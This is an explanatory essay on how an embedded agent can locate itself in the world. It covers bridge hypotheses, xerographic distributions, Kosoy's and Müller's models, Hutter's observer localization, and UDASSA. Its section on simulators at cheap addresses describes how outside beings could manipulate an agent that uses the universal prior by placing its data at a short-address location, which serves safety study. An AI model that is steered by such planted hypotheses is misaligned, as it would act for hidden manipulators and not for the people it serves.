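A more basic problem for a physical agent is that the channel is part of the world. In one of Bensinger's examples, a volcano doesn't harm an agent by feeding it unhelpful bits. A Cai that treats the surrounding tiles as a device that sends it colours will expect the rows of colour to continue after an anvil has crushed its tile, because it has no hypothesis in which they stop. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence has a matching gap. It adds up an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving simple ones more weight, and Soares notes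 that it has no clear value in cases like the Heating Up game. Bensinger adds that the designers aren't certain how an agent's percepts arise from physics, so they can't give the agent that certainty by making it more stubborn.

A recognizable symptom of a wrong bridge axiom is that the agent's model changes everywhere at once and by the same amount. If a forklift knocks the base of the robot arm two centimetres to the left, an arm that treats its position as fixed will conclude that every object in the hall has moved two centimetres to the right. Similarly, if someone swaps Cai's eastern and western inputs, Cai will search for a law of physics that reflects the grid. In such cases, the more likely explanation is that the agent has moved or that its sensors have changed.

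### A location learned as part of the bridge

If the same data bear on the tile and on the colour code, the obvious remedy is to learn them together. The agent's hypotheses then have the form "the world is like this, I am that part of it, and events there reach me as these data", and it updates each hypothesis as a whole. Bensinger imagines a larger Cai, with a sensor on its left side and a motor on its right, that learns from experience which region goes with its perceptions and which with its decisions. People also had to learn which organ they think with. They could not tell by introspection, and Aristotle thought that the brain cooled the blood.

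A bridge of this kind can also represent damage by including the physical conditions under which the agent receives no data at all, so the agent can predict and avoid dangers such as an anvil. The agent can never confirm this part of the bridge in its own case, since it can't update after its destruction. It has to infer these conditions from its general understanding of how its hardware produces data.

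The agent has to penalize complexity in the bridge hypothesis, or the bridge can explain its data regardless of what the world is like. Bensinger's example is a universe that consists of a single apricot, each of whose atoms has its own bridge to some complex experience. With enough such bridges, the apricot fits any data. But if the penalty is too large, the agent will prefer a world made of objects shaped just like its sensations, because the bridge can then be the trivial rule that the agent experiences whatever exists.

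How heavily a prior penalizes the length of the bridge can change which hypothesis it favors. Suppose Hypothesis A takes 40 bits for its physics and 6 for its bridge, and Hypothesis B takes 32 and 11. Their totals are 46 and 43 bits, so a universal prior gives B eight times the weight of A. If each bit of the bridge counts double, the totals become 52 and 54, and A has four times the weight of B on the same data. An agent that writes physics and bridge as one program doesn't need to set a separate penalty for the bridge, but its programming language still determines how many bits each part takes.

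Bensinger himself was uneasy about a permanent line between physical hypotheses and bridge hypotheses. Penalties that work for one kind of brain might fail when the agent enlarges its visual system and begins to receive data of a new type. A deeper objection concerns copies. In the corridor's two-robot world, suppose that the robots at cells 6 and 8 have identical data and will continue to. One bridge hypothesis reads the data off the first robot and another reads them off the second, and no observation will ever favour either. All that can separate them is the length of the two bridges. An agent that prefers the shorter one has learned nothing about where it is. It has adopted a prior over locations, which came from a penalty that its designer introduced for another purpose. (Hutter defends something close to this on purpose, charging a theory for the bits needed to find the observer in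 it.)

An agent can penalize the complexity of a bridge hypothesis too little or too much, and both errors are detectable. If the penalty is too small, the bridge's list of exceptions grows with the data, and the agent accounts perfectly for every past row but predicts the next one no better than chance. If the penalty is too large, the world model contains only what the agent perceives. Cai's model would then have four coloured neighbours and no corners. In Hypothesis A, magenta keeps coming back because the grey tile spends every second step in a corner, out of sight. Without corners, Cai could record that magenta appears every other time, but its model would have nowhere for the grey tile to go in between.

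### A separate distribution over copies

Cosmologists ran into the problem of identical copies because the universe may be so large that everything we know about it recurs elsewhere. Srednicki and Hartle (2009), in *Science in a Very Large Universe*, let $D_0$ stand for all the data that human science possesses, including its data about human beings, and suppose that the universe contains $N$ exact copies of $D_0$ in different places. A physical theory $T$ gives what they call third-person probabilities, such as the probability that a copy at a certain place will next record a certain result. To predict what we will record, we also need a probability for being each of the copies. They call this set of probabilities the xerographic distribution, after the process used in photocopiers. If $c_A$ is the probability that we are copy $A$, then the probability that we will next observe $q$ is

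$$P(q \mid T, c, D_0) = \sum_A c_A \, P(q \text{ at } A \mid T, D_0 \text{ at } A)$$

No theory of the universe's state and dynamics supplies the numbers $c_A$, even if it is deterministic and complete, because it doesn't mention us. Srednicki and Hartle therefore test the pair $(T, c)$, which they call a framework, against observation. They give $T$ and $c$ independent prior probabilities because $T$ concerns the whole universe and $c$ concerns a single small system in it. The main attraction of this separation is that it makes the assumption about which copy we are explicit, instead of leaving it implicit in a physical theory or a complexity penalty, so anyone can vary it while holding the physics fixed.

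They illustrate the method with a universe that goes through many cycles, each entirely red or entirely blue. Every cycle is equally likely to contain an observer. On one theory, all the cycles are red, and on the other only some are. We exist and see red. Suppose there are 1,000 cycles, 100 of them are red on the second theory, and each cycle has a probability of 0.1 of containing an observer. Third-person reasoning hardly distinguishes the theories, because all we know in third-person terms is that somebody sees red, and even on the second theory the probability of this is $1 - 0.9^{100}$, or 99.997 percent.

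First-person reasoning depends on $c$. Suppose we are equally likely to be any observer in the universe. Then the probability of seeing red is about 1 if all the cycles are red and 0.1 if 100 are. Suppose instead that we are equally likely to be any of the observers who see red. Then the probability is about 1 on either theory. Giving each of the four frameworks a prior of one quarter leads to these results:

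| Framework | Probability of what we see | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All red; we could be any observer | 1 | 32% |
| All red; we could be any observer who sees red | 1 | 32% |
| 100 red; we could be any observer | 0.1 | 3% |
| 100 red; we could be any observer who sees red | 1 | 32% |

The probability of the all-red theory has risen from 50 to 65 percent. The probability that we are among those who see red has also risen to 65 percent, but this rise is trivial, as Srednicki and Hartle acknowledge, because seeing red could hardly count against that assumption.

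In *Typicality Defended*, Don Page (2007) objected to an earlier paper by the same two authors, arguing that it is a cheat to judge theories by whether our data exist somewhere, because any theory of a sufficiently vast and varied universe would predict our data with near certainty, and observation could no longer tell such theories apart. The frameworks answer this objection only for some choices of $c$. With the assumption in the second and fourth rows, the theories are exactly as hard to tell apart as in third-person reasoning. Whether observation can distinguish them depends on how much prior weight goes to distributions that already have our data built in.

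The choice matters most for Boltzmann brains, which are observers with false memories, formed by random fluctuations in thermal noise. In some cosmological models they vastly outnumber ordinary observers. The usual argument, set out in *Why Boltzmann Brains Are Bad* (2017), makes the probability of our data roughly proportional to the fraction of observers who are ordinary, and so counts heavily against such models. Srednicki and Hartle keep the model and change $c$. Suppose one ordinary observer and 999 Boltzmann brains share our data, and only the ordinary observer will see an orderly sky a moment from now. If we are equally likely to be any of the thousand, the probability that we will see an orderly sky is 0.1 percent. If $c$ gives all its weight to the ordinary observer, the probability is 100 percent. Seeing an orderly sky therefore favours the second assumption by a thousand to one.

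This looks like choosing an assumption for the answer it gives. Srednicki and Hartle reply that the assumption makes predictions that could fail, and that no part of a framework, including the assumption of being typical, should start with a probability of one. They don't reject typicality in every case. When physicists measure a constant of nature, a few of their many counterparts across the universe get a badly wrong value by chance. To trust their own result, the physicists have to assume that they aren't among those few.

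A failed prediction shows that something in the pair is wrong but not which part, a problem philosophers of science know from the work of Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. *Scientific Realism and Primordial Cosmology* (2016) notes that these frameworks face this problem, and *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) adds that frameworks with different assumptions about typicality can make the same prediction. The number of possible assumptions also grows quickly with the number of domains. *Testing typicality in multiverse cosmology* (Azhar, 2015) extends the red-blue model to several domains and considers distributions confined to each possible group of them. Three domains make seven groups, and ten make 1,023. Only one of the distributions expresses the usual principle that we are typical of the whole.

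In *Cosmological Ontology and Epistemology* (2014), Page puts the same information inside the theory, holding that a complete theory must itself assign normalized probabilities to observations. The disagreement is partly about words, since Srednicki and Hartle concede that one could call the pair "the theory". The choice still matters to an agent's designer because it affects what the agent can reuse. An agent with a separate $c$ can keep a rule such as "any observer is equally likely to be me" when it replaces its physics, but it has to recalculate the probabilities because each theory contains different observers.

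A xerographic distribution also replaces only part of a bridge, because an agent must be able to recognize $D_0$ in a model before it can count the copies there. Srednicki and Hartle assume a classical description of the observer and of spacetime, in which the copies have definite places. Cai would need a colour code before it could tell which tiles receive its data. An agent of this design might therefore have a sound distribution over the wrong candidates. It can also go wrong by changing $c$ whenever a prediction fails, because it would then never revise its physics and would treat every failure as a discovery about who it is.

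### Agents without a separate bridge

Vanessa Kosoy (2014), in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, starts from an "innate model" that already contains the agent. (UDT is updateless decision theory, which chooses policies without first updating on one's location.) The model $N$ may describe little more than the agent's own computer, with registers for sensory input whose contents it leaves open. Every hypothesis $H$ about the universe is a program for the whole sequence of states, and it gets the weight

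$$2^{-L(H)}\left(1 - e^{-t(H)/t}\right)$$

where $L(H)$ is its length in bits, $t(H)$ is the time for which it agrees with $N$, and $t$ is the time for which the designer expects $N$ to hold. With $t$ set to 100 steps, take a 10-bit hypothesis that agrees with $N$ for 10 steps and a 13-bit hypothesis that agrees for 1,000. By length alone, the shorter one would have eight times the weight. The second factor is about 0.095 for the shorter hypothesis and almost 1 for the longer one, so the longer one ends up slightly ahead, by 57 to 43 percent.

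Kosoy argues that some such starting point is unavoidable, because nobody can program a machine without at least a guess about how it works. The guess needn't be permanent, since hypotheses can later depart from $N$. Kosoy's earlier post *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* treats the agent as a property of the universe's state at a given time, such as the contents of part of a computer. The agent is then physical from the start, and no separate rule is needed to locate it.

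In effect, the designer has moved the bridge into $N$, so the errors of a bridge axiom can return in a milder form. A hypothesis that disagrees with $N$ from the first step has a weight of zero, so if the designer was wrong about the wiring from the start, the agent can never learn the truth. The possible destruction of the machine also causes problems. If $N$ leaves it out, the agent will face what Kosoy calls a "weak anvil problem" on discovering that it is mortal, and it isn't obvious what it will then conclude. If $N$ includes it, the agent's sensations after destruction have no well-defined probabilities. Kosoy also expected the agent's probabilities about its own future experience to depend heavily on $N$. Within weeks, Kosoy's next post, *Updateless Intelligence Metrics in the Multiverse* (2014), described problems with the model and replaced it. Kosoy's later "bridge transform" returns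 to the task of finding the agent's computation in a model of the world.

The physicist Markus Müller does without both the world and the bridge. Müller (2018), in *Law without law*, begins with "observer states", strings of bits that encode everything an observer perceives and remembers at one moment. The basic law, which doesn't involve a universe, gives the probability of the next state from the earlier ones. In the simplest version, a state grows by one bit at each step, and Solomonoff induction gives the probability of that bit. Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, renames these "self states" and insists that the probabilities are objective chances, which determine what the observer ought to believe, rather than the observer's opinions.

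Müller holds that an agent is a pattern that all its copies realize. He therefore rejects physicists' usual assumption that an agent with many indistinguishable copies is one of them and doesn't know which. On his view, there is no hidden fact about whether the agent is a Boltzmann brain, and its next experience depends only on the pattern. Since a record of an orderly past makes an orderly future the simplest continuation, the agent should expect to go on seeing an ordinary world, however many Boltzmann brains there are.

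His best argument is that existing physics gives such an agent no answer. Jones and Müller (2024), in *On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations*, use the name "Restriction A" for the fact that a physical theory can't always give one joint set of probabilities for what all agents will observe. In some cases it can't even determine what a single agent should expect. Suppose a machine scans you, destroys the original and makes a number of copies. If there are ten, equal probabilities may seem natural. Müller asks what you should expect if there are infinitely many, each slightly less like you than the one before. Equal probabilities are then impossible, and it isn't clear where the copies stop being you.

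The theory has to recover the ordinary world from the bits alone, and Müller proves a result of this kind for the simplest version. If a computable process could generate an observer's bits, and the shortest program for it is $K$ bits long, then with a probability of at least $2^{-K}$ the observer's chances will come to match that process in the long run. The observer can then treat the process as an external world that contains the observer. This lower bound is higher for simpler processes: one in 1,024 for a 10-bit program and about one in a million for a 20-bit one. The figures depend on the choice of universal machine, and Müller counts as predictions only what holds for every choice. He also regards the simplest version as unrealistic, partly because its observers never forget anything.

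Some consequences are hard to accept. Müller imagines a simulated woman, Charlie, on someone's desk. Her watcher leaves her memory untouched but places a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house. On the watcher's screen, she will soon look astonished. But the probabilities of what she experiences next depend only on her self state, which hasn't changed, so she herself will probably see a street without a rabbit. Müller calls the being on the screen a "probabilistic changeling". In ordinary cases, he argues, other people's memories contain enough about the shared world that the probabilities of what they will experience agree with the probabilities of what we will see happen to them.

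For someone building a robot, the more serious problem is that in Müller's theory every self state has a successor. Müller accepts the implication that switching off a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of those inside it. A robot that planned by this rule would resemble the Cai that expects colours after the anvil, and would see no reason of its own to avoid the anvil. Müller intends his theory to describe what happens to observers, not to serve as a design for machines, and he says it would never be a practical replacement for physics. But his predictions about copies and simulations are private by construction, since every copy will report having woken up as expected and nobody else can check what a copied person went on to experience.

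Location matters to some extent even here. Müller says in a footnote that an observer is likely to find itself in a process only if the world and the observer's place in it both have short descriptions, because the program that generates the observer's bits has to specify both.

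## Weighing possible locations by how short their descriptions are

If a program has to specify both a world and a place in it, an agent can compare places by how many bits each one adds to the program. Hutter (2010), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses this comparison to judge physical theories. Astronomers moved humanity from the center of the world to one planet among several, and then to a planet orbiting one star among billions. Some physicists now add other universes. The larger worlds allowed simpler or more accurate laws, but each move raised a new question, such as why we are on this planet and not another. Hutter argues that if the world in our theories keeps growing, the theories will eventually predict nothing.

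Hutter uses "theory of everything" for a program that could simulate the whole universe. An observer can't use such a program to work out what to expect without also specifying where they are in that universe. Hutter calls this addition observer localization, and he calls a theory that includes it a complete theory of everything.

### A program for the world and a program for the observer

Let $q$ be a program that makes the universal machine $U$ write out a universe as an endless string of bits, $U(q) = u^q$. Hutter suggests thinking of the string as the file of a high-resolution film that runs from the big bang to the end of time. A second program, $s$, reads this string and writes the observer's data:

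$$U(s, u^q) = o^{sq}$$

Hutter's stand-in for the observer is a video camera. The program $s$ therefore has to contain the camera's position, its orientation and what it is able to record, so it does the work of a bridge hypothesis as well as giving a location. If $o_{1:t}$ is the data that the observer has actually received up to time $t$, Hutter selects the pair

$$(q^*, s^*) = \arg\min_{q,\,s}\{\ell(q) + \ell(s) : o^{sq}_{1:t} = o_{1:t}\}$$

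He picks the pair with the smallest total length among those that reproduce the data exactly, then runs it further to predict later data. If a theory only gives the data a probability $P(o_{1:t})$, he adds $-\log_2 P(o_{1:t})$ bits to the total, which is one bit for each fair coin toss that the theory can't predict.

The move from Earth-centered to Sun-centered astronomy shows the trade-off between the lengths of $q$ and $s$. In the Sun-centered system, Earth is one of eight planets, so picking it out takes $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. The program $s$ must also convert positions around the Sun into positions in our sky. Hutter prefers the Sun-centered system if it shortens $q$ by more than it lengthens $s$. Suppose that dropping the epicycles shortens $q$ by 200 bits, and that adding the conversion and the planet's number lengthens $s$ by 60. The Sun-centered description is then 140 bits shorter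 overall, before counting the benefit of its better accuracy.

Specifying a location in a much larger universe also takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about $3 \times 10^{22}$ stars have ever existed, so picking out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out one person among 7 billion takes 33 more, and the planet takes 3, for a total of 111. He guesses that a program for the standard model of particle physics and gravity would fill about ten pages, or 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth as long. That would still be 16,000 bits, so specifying the location adds less than one percent. By this measure, physicists were right to accept a huge universe in which we occupy an unremarkable place.

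### Why a world that contains everything predicts nothing

Hutter's extreme case is a world made by writing the whole numbers in binary, one after another:

$$1,\,10,\,11,\,100,\,101,\,110,\,111,\,1000 \ldots \;\rightarrow\; 110111001011101111000\ldots$$

A very short program prints this string, and every finite string occurs somewhere in it, including the film of our universe. If only the length of $q$ counted, this program would rank above every physical theory.

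An observer whose data so far are 0010 can find them starting at the seventh digit, followed by a 1. But 0010 occurs infinitely often in the string, and in the long run a 0 follows it as often as a 1 does. To predict the next digit, the observer needs the address of the right occurrence, which for most data is about as long as the data. There are 1,048,576 possible strings of 20 bits but only 1,023 addresses shorter than 10 bits, so fewer than one in a thousand of those strings can have such an address.

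A world in which every computable universe exists is a milder case. A program of fixed length can run all other programs, but the observer still has to specify which of them generates his universe, and this takes as many bits as an ordinary theory of that universe. The total length is therefore that of the ordinary theory plus a constant. Hutter concludes that this multiverse theory is nearly as good as the correct ordinary theory, but that it is useless without an ordinary theory.

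Hutter supports the preference for short programs with a counting argument. Suppose that all 20-bit programs are equally likely to have generated our universe. A 10-bit program followed by ten bits that the machine never reads still generates the same universe, and there are 1,024 ways to fill in those ten bits. A 13-bit program leaves seven bits to fill, which gives 128 ways. We are therefore eight times as likely to be in the universe of the 10-bit program. Because Hutter assumes an observer who sees the entire universe and so needs no address, this argument doesn't show that short addresses deserve more weight than long ones. For that, he has to assume separately that the observer's program is random too.

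### UDASSA

Hutter's rule selects a single pair, whereas an agent that doesn't know where it is needs a weight for every pair. Wei Dai proposed such a weighting on a mailing list in the late 1990s. Hal Finney set it out in *Summary of UDASSA*, and Paul Christiano arrived at the same idea in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* before learning of Dai's version. The acronym joins the universal distribution, another name for the universal prior, to the "absolute self-selection assumption". According to this assumption, you should regard your present observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments. Finney defines an observer-moment as a slice of someone's experience so short that nothing perceptibly changes within it. The probability of drawing observer-moment $x$ is proportional to

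$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum covers every program that writes a description of $x$ and then stops. The usual practice is to weigh universes by simplicity and then use some other rule to choose among the observers in them. Christiano instead applies the universal prior to experiences directly. Finney strongly suspects that most of the weight of observers like us comes from programs in two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects the observer. These are Hutter's $q$ and $s$, except that their lengths now determine a probability.

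A reader of Christiano's post objected that this weighting should lead to solipsism. A universe and a pointer to an observer determine the observer's experience, so the experience alone must be at least as simple as the two together. Christiano replied that an experience's simplicity is defined by the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and that this program probably simulates a universe and uses a pointer to find the observer. Specifying a few physical laws and a pointer takes fewer bits than listing the contents of a brain.

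His reply works only for observers with enough data. Hutter guesses that the route through physics takes about 16,000 bits, so a program that prints a 1,000-bit observer-moment directly would be far shorter. Leuenberger (2017), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, cites an estimate that a human brain can store at least a petabyte, which puts people well past the threshold. A robot that someone has just switched on may be below it, and would then give most of its weight to programs that contain no world. The same reader asked Christiano whether all of relativity and quantum mechanics is really implicit in the mind of an ancient thinker such as Socrates. That depends on whether a shorter program could generate the same thoughts by simulating a cruder, smaller world.

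### The cost of singling out one observer among many

Suppose that a world's program has $L$ bits and that the world contains $N$ observers, each with an address of $k$ bits. The machine has to know where an address ends, so no address can be the beginning of another. If coin flips supply the address, each one comes up with a probability of $2^{-k}$, and at most one of them can come up. The probabilities therefore add up to at most one:

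$$N \cdot 2^{-k} \le 1, \quad\text{so}\quad k \ge \log_2 N$$

With the shortest possible addresses, each observer has weight $2^{-(L + \log_2 N)} = 2^{-L}/N$, and all $N$ together have weight $2^{-L}$. Each address takes 3 extra bits for eight observers and 10 for 1,024, but the total weight of the world stays the same.

In the incubator case, suppose the program for the machine and its surroundings takes $L$ bits. The result of the coin toss takes one more. If the coin fell tails, there is only one man, so locating him takes no more bits. If it fell heads, one further bit specifies which of the two men is receiving the data.

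| Hypothesis | Length in bits | Probability in the dark | Probability after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails, black beard | $L+1$ | 50% | 67% |
| Heads, black beard | $L+2$ | 25% | 33% |
| Heads, white beard | $L+2$ | 25% | 0% |

The man in the dark therefore gives tails a probability of 1/2, and raises it to 2/3 when he sees that his beard is black. The self-sampling assumption, which divides each world's probability evenly among its observers, gives the same answers. An AIXI-like agent with a reflective oracle would reason in the same way if its programs had these lengths. It counts a place as a possible location for itself only if that place receives exactly the data in its memory.

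The calculation depends on several assumptions about how a program encodes its environment:

- The shortest programs for the man's data simulate the incubator's world and then read the data out of it.
- One stretch of each program describes the world and another describes the reading, so that their lengths add up.
- The heads world takes no more bits to describe than the tails world, although it contains an extra room and an extra man.
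- Apart from the bit that chooses between the two men, reading a man's data costs the same in both worlds.
- Longer programs that produce the same data divide their weight in the same proportions as the shortest ones.

Nobody has proved that these hold for any standard universal machine. The second could fail if a program uses the same bits twice. For example, the machine might treat the description of the physics as a coordinate and read out whatever is at that point. Specifying the location of an observer there would then take almost no extra bits.

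### Coordinates or a search

The incubator calculation uses an address that numbers the men who exist, but a program could give coordinates instead, under the same weighting rule. Suppose the incubator's building has eight places where a room could be, so that specifying a place takes 3 bits whether or not the other places are empty. All three positions then take $L+4$ bits. The probability of tails is 1/3 in the dark and 1/2 after the man sees his black beard. The self-indication assumption, which favors worlds with more observers, gives the same answers.

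More generally, suppose that a world has $V$ places with equally long coordinates and that $N$ of them contain an observer with your data. The total weight of being one of these observers is

$$2^{-L} \cdot \frac{N}{V}$$

which depends on how densely they fill the world. A second copy in an existing world doubles the weight. A world that is ten times as large and contains ten times as many copies gains nothing, because each coordinate takes about 3.3 more bits. This helps to explain why Finney can write that copies count, and Christiano that two simulations of a brain get twice the probability of one. Both claims hold if the second copy goes into a place that already had an address.

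A program could also search the world for everything that fits a description and take one item from the resulting list. If $M$ things fit, specifying one takes about $\log_2 M$ bits on top of the description itself, and the weight depends on the share of the $M$ things that have your data. A short description such as "any region of matter" produces a very long list. A description that fits only brains produces a shorter list, but it has to define a brain in the language of physics.

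The universal prior adds up the contributions of all these methods. In practice the shortest one contributes most of the total, because a method that is 10 bits shorter than another gets about a thousand times as much weight. Whether the man in the incubator should say 1/2 or 1/3 therefore depends on which method is shortest on the chosen machine.

### Dependence on the choice of machine

Two universal machines can run each other's programs through interpreters. If each interpreter takes at most $c$ bits, the two machines' weights for any string differ by a factor of at most $2^c$. Finney relies on this bound when he calls the universal prior perhaps the only natural choice. His argument has some force for an agent that predicts a stream of data, because a poor choice of machine adds at most $c$ bits to the agent's total loss, and new data eventually outweigh that.

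The choice of machine affects how many bits it takes to pick out each location, and two copies with identical data never receive evidence that could outweigh this effect. Suppose the heads world contains a white-bearded man and a black-bearded man, while the tails world contains only a black-bearded man. Suppose also that one machine takes 1 bit to pick out the white-bearded man in the heads world and 3 bits to pick out the black-bearded one. The hypotheses then have lengths of $L+1$ bits for tails, $L+2$ for heads with a white beard, and $L+4$ for heads with a black beard. The probability of tails is 8/13 while the man is in the dark and 8/9 after he sees that his beard is black.

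| How the program finds the man | Tails in the dark | Tails after seeing a black beard |
|---|---|---|
| By number, one bit for either man | 50% | 67% |
| By coordinates in a building with eight places | 33% | 50% |
| By number, with the black-bearded man costing 2 bits more | 62% | 89% |

In the discussion below *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Dai asked which machine to choose and added that the method seems to ignore any copies of you in worlds that no program can compute. Christiano answered that he had no idea how to choose and hoped that a good argument would turn up. Leuenberger proposes that researchers agree on one mechanism, preferably one better suited than a Turing machine to networks such as spacetime and the brain. Agreement would give everyone the same probabilities, but it wouldn't show that you are more likely to be the person in one room than his copy in the next.

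### Extra weight for places with simple descriptions

The method's main advantage in infinite worlds comes from using addresses of unequal length. Imagine an endless row of rooms numbered from 1, each containing an identical person. Nobody can give each person the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. But in one standard code, the number $n$ is written in binary, with one 0 in front for every digit after the first. Room 1 becomes 1, room 2 becomes 010 and room 4 becomes 00100. The corresponding weights are 1/2 for room 1, 1/8 each for rooms 2 and 3, 1/32 each for rooms 4 to 7 and so on. Over the whole row, they add up to 1.

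Christiano hopes that the same effect explains why you aren't a Boltzmann brain. Most such brains form extremely late, and most late moments take many digits to write down. In the earlier example, one ordinary observer and 999 Boltzmann brains share the same data. If each brain's address is 20 bits longer than the observer's, all 999 together have only about 0.1 percent of the observer's weight. In Srednicki and Hartle's terms, the machine has supplied the xerographic distribution. However, some very late moments have short descriptions. The year $10^{10^{10}}$ takes only a few symbols to write, so a brain that formed in exactly that year would get far more weight than brains that formed in nearby years.

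In finite worlds the inequality is hard to justify, because it seems odd to give a person less weight only because his room's number takes more digits. Under the code above, the person in room 1 has four times the weight of an identical person in room 2. If these two are the only people in a building and both know about the code, each will be 80 percent confident of being in room 1. Each should then accept a bet that wins 30 dollars in room 1 and loses 70 in room 2, because its expected value is 10 dollars. When both accept, one wins 30 dollars and the other loses 70.

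Defenders can reply that nobody expects door numbers to determine the shortest address, and that any probabilities over infinitely many people have to be unequal somewhere. They can add that among a million people, at most 512 could have addresses shorter than 10 bits, because no address can be the beginning of another, so most people would be treated similarly. But those few could still have most of the weight, as the person in room 1 does. Replacing the door number with another feature doesn't help much. If standing beside an easily described landmark shortens a person's address, the theory implies that you are more likely to be standing beside one. Some defenders accept this but doubt that the effect is large for something like a supermassive black hole, which is itself complicated to describe.

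A reader of Christiano's post raised a similar objection. "Ten heads" is shorter to write than a mixed sequence of ten tosses, so he asked whether he should expect to see ten heads more often than once in 1,024 tries. Christiano answered that the probability might be slightly higher, and that the same is true of ordinary Solomonoff induction. In both cases the program has to specify the outcome of each toss within a lawful world, and a rule such as "these ten all came up heads" saves a few bits.

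### Rocks, thick computers and simulated people

A long enough table can pair the physical states of a scratched rock with the moments of someone's conscious life, much as enough bridges could make Bensinger's apricot fit any data. UDASSA gives such readings little weight because their descriptions are long, so it doesn't have to define an observer to discount them. The table must contain all the observer's data, so if the data is a million incompressible bits, the table takes about a million bits to describe. Reading the same data from a real brain takes a general rule for decoding brains and an address of perhaps 111 bits. Unless that rule is enormously long, the rock's share of the weight is negligible.

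Christiano found the method most useful for simulated minds. Suppose a computer two atoms thick runs a simulation of you, and an engineer slices it into two computers, each one atom thick. If the slicing created a second person, it would be hard to say exactly when. On Christiano's account, the number of copies doubles but each becomes harder to specify, and the two effects cancel. Before the slicing, a program could read your thoughts from either layer of the thick computer, and afterwards it can read them from either thin computer, so the total weight is the same.

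The drawback is that a simulation on a thick computer counts twice as much as the same simulation on a thin one. Dai asked whether someone in a thick computer would really be indifferent between moving to a thin one and letting a coin toss decide whether the simulation ends. The view implies indifference because both options halve the expected weight. One can avoid this result by assuming that the address is a program that finds the computer once and then follows it through time, since losing a layer would hardly lengthen such a program. But this assumption replaces the method of addressing that gave Christiano his answer.

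Leuenberger builds this dependence on the medium into a formula. He multiplies the number of minds of each kind by a "substrate dependent factor", the average of $2^{-k}$ over minds of that kind, where $k$ is roughly the number of bits needed to extract a mind from the physical world. If there are $|S|$ simulated and $|R|$ real human mind-states, with factors $f_S$ and $f_R$, the probability of being simulated is about

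$$\frac{|S|\, f_S}{|S|\, f_S + |R|\, f_R}$$

If there are a thousand simulated mind-states for every real one, counting alone gives a 99.9 percent probability of being simulated. But if a simulated mind takes 10 more bits to extract than a real one, it counts for 1/1,024 as much, and the probability falls to about 49 percent. Leuenberger concludes that Nick Bostrom's simulation argument is incomplete because it counts all minds equally. He also accepts an ethical consequence that others may take as a reason to reject the formula. If engineers built artificial minds that were extremely hard to extract from the physics, their experiences would have almost no weight, and exploiting them fully would be acceptable, even if they behaved exactly like minds that do count. He would still give artificial minds appropriate rights until someone has built such hardware and calculated its factor.

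### Simulators at cheap addresses

Someone might also manipulate the agent by writing data at a location with a short address. Christiano made this argument about the universal prior, and Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* develops it. Some worlds with short programs may contain intelligent beings with enormous computing power. Suppose they realize that an agent somewhere else bases important decisions on the universal prior. They could copy the data that the agent has received so far to a place in their own world with a very short address, such as the first cell of a grid. A program that runs their world and reads out that cell then fits the agent's data perfectly. If the program is short enough, the agent will give weight to its predictions, and the beings can influence the agent through what they write next.

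Whether the beings succeed depends on how many bits each hypothesis takes. Nobody can calculate the real numbers, so the ones here are invented. Suppose that their world and the agent's take equally long programs, that the agent's true address takes 100 bits, and that the address of the easily specified cell takes 20. The beings don't know which agent to imitate, so suppose they prepare data for $2^{60}$ candidates, and the program needs 60 more bits to pick out the right one. The false hypothesis then takes 80 bits beyond the physics and the true one takes 100, so the false one gets about a million times the weight. If the beings had to consider $2^{100}$ candidates, the false hypothesis would take 120 bits, and the true one would get about a million times the weight.

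One possible reply is that the beings would have to simulate the agent's world to work out its data, so a prior that also penalized long computations would give less weight to hypotheses involving them. But that prior could also penalize the agent's true world, which may itself take a great deal of computation. Another reply is that the agent could act as if nobody were simulating it, which would leave the beings with no influence. It would then need a way to recognize such hypotheses among arbitrary programs, which aren't labeled with what happens in their worlds. The argument shows that the shortest address that fits the data may belong to a place that someone chose because its address was short.

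### Weights without anticipation

UDASSA gives each observer-moment a weight but doesn't connect one moment to the next. Dai objects that people need that connection to know what to expect. Suppose a machine copies you now and copies the copy an hour later. Two hours from now, three people will remember being you. The probability that you will be the original could be 1/2, because the first copying split you in two, or 1/3, because the original is one of three people. The weights of the three later moments don't settle this, because they don't specify which earlier moments the later ones continue.

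Finney left the problem open. In his summary, he asked when you are a given pattern of information and whether you stay the same one, and he suggested only that people facing a high-weight future and a low-weight future should expect the high-weight one. Christiano said he didn't understand the continuity of experience and so wouldn't try to be selfish. On this stricter view, there is no fact about becoming one copy or the other, and a person chooses the action that leads to the best weighted collection of observer-moments.

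Leuenberger offers a partial replacement for the missing connection. He derives how much the present mind-state $a$ should value the utility of another mind-state $b$. This weight is roughly proportional to $2^{-K(b \mid a)}$, where $K(b \mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns $a$ into $b$. He applies the formula to a teleporter that destroys a traveler and builds a replica elsewhere. If the replica's mind-state the day after has about as much weight as the traveler's would have had without the trip, teleporting is an acceptable way to travel. If it has almost none, teleporting is like suicide. But the formula measures how much to care about $b$, not the probability that you will wake up as $b$, and it can give weight to a stranger who thinks like you. Müller's theory does provide chances for the next experience, but only by treating them as fundamental instead of starting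 from a world.

Dai eventually abandoned UDASSA for updateless decision theory. He has also suggested that the weights might measure how much a person cares about each observer-moment rather than how likely it is. That would remove the puzzle of how a room number could affect where someone is, but it would raise the question of why anyone should care less about a person whose location takes longer to describe.

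### How much the method settles

Christiano acknowledged that UDASSA had serious shortcomings, but he once called it the only framework he would feel comfortable using to make a real decision. Critics open to the universal prior as an ideal of reasoning still doubt that it helps much with questions of location. They grant that it handles infinite populations better than its rivals, at least in principle, and that it doesn't require a whole number of observers when counting them is difficult. Their main complaint is that nobody knows what it implies. Suppose that a coin toss creates ten identical people on heads and ninety on tails, in rooms that differ in their numbers, furniture and distance from a landmark. Rules that count observers give an answer immediately. To apply UDASSA, one first has to find the shortest program that extracts each person's data, which no one can do even in this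 simple example.

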